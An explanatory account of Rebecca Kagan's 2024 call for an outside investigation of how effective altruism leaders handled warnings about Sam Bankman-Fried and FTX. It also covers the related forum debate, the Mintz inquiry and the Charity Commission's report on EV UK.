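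On 3 April 2024, Kagan proposed an investigation, "done externally and shared publicly", of the mistakes the EA community had made in its relationship with FTX. She did so in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She also called for "significantly more clarity" about who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for. She thought CEA was a logical place for both projects, but suggested that leaders of other EA organisations, some people at Open Philanthropy, and attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people in senior EA roles, could also take them on. She did not plan to do the work herself.

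Kagan complained about ignored warnings and a lack of interest in reform, without claiming that anyone knew of the fraud or should have detected it. Many of the replies were still about detecting fraud, the part of the leaders' record that is easiest to defend.

### The Mintz investigation

By the time Kagan wrote, the law firm Mintz had finished investigating EV's relationship with FTX. Robinson had reported in December 2023 that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. Kagan considered the investigation far too narrow because it dealt mainly with EV's legal exposure, and she also objected that EV kept most of the results private. As a former trustee, she was better placed than most critics to know what EV wanted from it.

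Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, at first described the inquiry as limited to legal risk. Two days later he corrected himself in a comment on Kagan's post, saying he now understood that it had covered somewhat more. He thought this might include policies on conflicts of interest, but he couldn't be sure because EV had not published the inquiry's scope. MacAskill described it more broadly on a podcast, as an investigation into relationships between the charity and FTX. Whatever else Mintz examined, the finding that EV published is about knowledge of a crime. A leader could have been unaware of the fraud and still have had good reason not to recommend Bankman-Fried to other people.

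### Could leaders have detected the fraud?

Even people who distrusted Bankman-Fried don't seem to have suspected anything on this scale. In 2018 several early staff left Alameda Research, the trading firm he founded before FTX, after a dispute with him. According to an extract in the forum thread *There is a new Time article*, Time magazine reported that none of the early employees who had seen his behaviour anticipated the fraud, and one told it there had been no "smoking gun".

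Ian Turner, a commenter on Kagan's post, pointed out that professional investors had also missed the fraud at FTX, despite having better access to information and more incentive to look. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that investors had less reason to care than Turner supposed. An investment with a 30 percent chance of being a fraud that wipes out the whole stake, and a 70 percent chance of doubling it, is still attractive because it returns an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times the original money. Another commenter, Jason, added that investors lose no more from fraud than from ordinary business failure, while a charity that takes stolen money faces legal, ethical and reputational trouble that a donor's honest bankruptcy would not cause. These replies weaken Turner's argument, but the investors' failure still makes it hard to believe that charities with no access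 to FTX's accounts could have found the fraud themselves.

Ben West, who had run CEA on an interim basis in 2023, doubted that an investigation would teach anyone much about preventing fraud, because it would mostly examine rumours, which are a poor way to detect it. A bank whose executives relied on gossip to catch embezzlers wouldn't respond to a theft by trying to improve the gossip. West preferred to look at the controls that publicly traded companies must use, and perhaps have companies whose founders plan to give their profits away voluntarily pledge to adopt them.

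Habryka thought the failure of rumours was a reason to investigate, because EA's leaders still relied on them and a detailed study of FTX would show people why they needed something better. West answered that anyone who wanted an alternative could work on it directly. In West's view, the main obstacles were that few people in EA understood fraud management and that nobody had formal authority over donors, and an inquiry would not change either of these.

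West was probably right on this narrow point. Jason thought that the way FTX mixed customers' money with its own would have alarmed a competent auditor within days, and he suggested that charities ask for outside assurances before taking very large gifts from certain donors. Charities can adopt this rule without knowing who heard what about Bankman-Fried in 2018.

### The warnings about his character

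David Mathers, another commenter, objected to West's use of the word "rumour". He wrote that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had told others about serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. Mathers also wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but was worth backing anyway. Bensinger agreed about the word but was more cautious about blaming leaders. He replied that everyone has some chance of turning out to be untrustworthy, so it matters how strong the evidence was at the time. An investigation could help to establish how strong it was.

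An anonymous forum user supported Kagan's demand in a long post, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (2024), which collected the public evidence. The writer began with Bankman-Fried's early ties to EA organisations. He gave 80,000 Hours at least £100,000 before 2017, roughly a tenth or more of what it raised in its first six years. He was also a large donor to CEA, sat on its board and worked for about two months as its director of development, just before he founded Alameda. The writer did not object to taking his money at that stage, but argued that it gave leaders a reason to think well of him when complaints arrived, and that they had barely mentioned it in their later reflections.

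Time reported, citing four people with knowledge of the discussions, that in 2018 Tara Mac Aulay and others warned several EA leaders about Bankman-Fried, including MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Mac Aulay had co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried and had earlier been CEA's chief operating officer. According to Time, she questioned his honesty and said he had manoeuvred to take full control of the company after promising not to.

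MacAskill has said that he heard about the dispute only after it was over, and that the complaints were about poor management and excessive risk. Karnofsky has acknowledged that he heard from some of the people who left and could see reasons for concern about Bankman-Fried's integrity. But he did not think he knew enough to go around denouncing him, and he said some of this "does feel regrettable in hindsight".

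It is also unclear how CEA responded. Semafor reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. Time reported an internal CEA investigation, which one person said MacAskill had partly conducted. According to the anonymous writer, no EA leader had publicly acknowledged either as of July 2024. MacAskill says he asked an investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. Bankman-Fried agreed to step down in 2019, when CEA was starting to reform the board.

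Leaders vouched for Bankman-Fried after these events. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for him, MacAskill answered "Very much so!", according to messages that Time published. MacAskill has since said he was too trusting of people.

A later warning came in July 2022, four months before FTX went bankrupt. According to The New Yorker, someone told a private online group of EA leaders that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation might get "much, much worse". The message presented this mainly as a public relations risk. One member of the group told the magazine that the warning drew surprisingly little response. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the messages. The anonymous writer knew of no leader who had publicly acknowledged the warning except to deny having seen it.

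Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people speaking to journalists, so it doesn't establish that any particular leader ignored a clear warning. The anonymous writer also thought it extremely unlikely that leaders had known about the fraud or should have expected it. But the disagreements are about specific conversations, messages and board decisions. An investigator could check many of them if given access to records that ordinary members of the movement can't see.

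The commenter Michael_PJ thought people already knew enough. He wrote that probably nobody had been complicit and various people had made bad judgements or failed to listen to useful rumours. He thought the general lesson was to be more careful with charismatic people who have few scruples and a lot of money, and that the people and organisations that had trusted Bankman-Fried could work out the rest for themselves. That is reasonable if one only wants the general lesson, but he concedes much of what Kagan alleged and would leave the people who may have made the mistakes to judge their own conduct.

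Bensinger had anticipated the argument in an imaginary debate, which he wrote because nobody had yet defended the lack of an inquiry. He gave his opponent some strong points, including that leaders who had trusted Bankman-Fried were among his victims and that critics would seize on their smallest errors. Bensinger answered that many people in EA had learned what happened through casual conversations with friends, whom they wanted to believe and who had reasons to leave things out. While 80,000 Hours and others were presenting Bankman-Fried as a hero, some people thought he was untrustworthy and had evidence for it. Bensinger wanted to know why the two groups had never argued it out. He was willing to let investigators omit some names to protect innocent people.

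### Openness after the collapse

A few days before Kagan's post, Robinson wrote in the Washington Post that his organisation had reformed its governance, "replacing leadership on the board and the staff". Habryka replied that he knew of no staff dismissed over FTX, although many had quit. The anonymous writer thought the claim about the board could also mislead, since Kagan had left it in protest. MacAskill said on a podcast that the FTX collapse had not directly caused the turnover among EA leaders, and gave exhaustion and a wish for more focus as reasons. The board had changed, but people leaving because they are tired or unhappy is not evidence that an organisation has corrected its mistakes.

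There was some evidence that leaders had changed how they worked. A CEA employee posted the results of a survey of 39 people who attended the Meta Coordination Forum. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 7 (very significant change), they gave an average rating of 4.0 for how much people like them should change their work because of FTX, and 4.2 for how much they had actually changed. Habryka responded that any crisis this large would change people's behaviour, even if they had learned the wrong lesson. The survey measured only how much the leaders thought they had changed, so it couldn't settle that objection.

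Habryka also said that, as far as he knew, no major EA organisation had a system for whistleblowers. Another commenter who had studied the subject said this was wrong, because many EA organisations, including both EV charities, had whistleblower policies. Jason replied that such policies might still protect people poorly in a field with many small organisations and one dominant funder.

Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on possible reforms with Julia Wise and Sam Donald, did not have the impression that Kagan's criticisms were common among other trustees or executives. Replying to the anonymous writer's post, he guessed that most trustees left because the months after the collapse were so stressful. He had talked to some of the people involved but said he had not been particularly close to events. His comment is therefore weak evidence about the board, and it is not evidence that Kagan was mistaken.

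He partly supported Kagan's complaint about a lack of interest in an investigation, though he blamed leaders for it less than she did. He thought the leaders of Open Philanthropy and CEA had little interest in a deep one because they saw no great mystery about FTX and did not expect it to happen again. In November 2023 Gooen, Wise and Donald had listed a comprehensive investigation among four projects they would like to see, but they lacked the capacity to do it.

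### Who could have carried it out?

In April 2024, someone who had helped with EA's response to the collapse gave Bensinger a list of practical obstacles, which he posted without naming the person. Lawyers were advising people not to talk about FTX. Old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court might force investigators to hand over what witnesses had told them. The people involved were already overworked. The person did not think leaders were mainly protecting their reputations. Habryka disagreed, and thought fear of bad publicity had led people to set such a high standard for any inquiry that nobody would start one.

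Speaking out carried a real legal risk. Jason noted that Alameda's bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead, in a case dismissed the month before. But he thought organisations could make speaking less risky by releasing former trustees from some of their duties and promising not to sue anyone for libel over FTX. Someone could also guarantee to pay speakers' legal fees, which would discourage weak lawsuits, because plaintiffs often use the threat of large legal bills to force a settlement. These measures might have made it easier for Kagan to publish her own account.

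Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was a trustee of EV UK when FTX collapsed, thought a proper outside investigation could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also thought that witnesses would tell investigators less if they promised to publish everything, but that readers would have to trust the investigators' judgement if they held facts back. He suggested that several sensible people, including some from outside EA, gather facts in private and each write their own account. He still broadly favoured more investigation, and he did not fully understand why EV had not shared more of what it had learned from Mintz.

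Michael_PJ raised a more basic objection, that "EA" is not an entity and so cannot investigate itself. In Michael_PJ's view, someone had to say who should investigate whom, and what the money would otherwise be spent on. Jason answered that most forum users couldn't know who might get funding, and that good investigations often start with a list of questions rather than suspects. Michael_PJ accepted much of this but still wanted proposals to be more specific.

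Kagan's call for an investigation was fairly specific, since she had named CEA. But CEA was still legally part of EV and Bankman-Fried had sat on its board, so it would have needed outsiders to investigate. The objection also supports her other proposal, because if nobody is responsible for EA as a whole, nobody has the job of finding out what went wrong. Gooen and the anonymous writer largely agreed that Open Philanthropy held most of the power because it supplied most of the money, and Gooen thought it did not regard itself as accountable to the community. The anonymous writer wanted community representatives on CEA's board and less dependence on a single funding programme.

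### Responses and later reforms

Robinson, who had become chief executive of CEA about six weeks earlier, replied on the day of Kagan's post. He wrote that he had contacted her directly and that engaging seriously with the questions was a priority for him, but that he would wait until he could discuss them thoroughly. He was also starting a planned six-week break.

Later that month a CEA employee told Bensinger that CEA had another reason for caution, because the Charity Commission's inquiry into EV UK was still open and the regulator might misread a frank remark about mistakes. Bensinger then found the silence less puzzling, though he still thought CEA might be underestimating the harm it did. Habryka replied that CEA could support an inquiry by someone else. The anonymous writer later stated that the Commission's inquiry had ended in December 2023. But according to the Commission's report,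 it opened on 19 December 2022 and closed when the report came out on 22 May 2024, so it was still open in April, when the employee raised the concern.

The Commission examined the risk to EV UK's assets and how the trustees governed the charity. It judged the trustees' response favourably and found that they had set aside the FTX money and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency under money-laundering law. But EV UK had given trustees and staff no formal training on conflicts of interest. It had also failed to follow its own financial policies as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

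Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Charity Commission's report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". It quoted the Commission's conclusion that EV UK had "sought to put these things right" but left out the first half of the sentence, which identified "these things" as weaknesses in the charity and its governance. Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, said the regulator had wanted to make sure that EV had protected itself from financial or reputational damage. The report doesn't cover the warnings of 2018 or how people across EA had promoted Bankman-Fried.

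Some members of the movement tried to investigate on their own. In April 2024 a different anonymous user posted a review of EA's part in Bankman-Fried's career, starting with his decision to earn money for charity, and concluded that the biggest questions were about the creation of the FTX Foundation and its Future Fund. In August Evan Gaensbauer, a long-time participant in EA, announced that he had decided to begin his own investigation and was looking for funding, partly from outside the movement. Neither had the authority to make organisations open their records.

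Robinson's October 2024 retrospective set out EV's own lessons, but it was an insider's account, not the external inquiry Kagan had wanted. People in the movement were still linking to *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* as late as July 2025, in a post about structural flaws in EA. No outside investigation of the kind she proposed is known to have appeared by late 2026.
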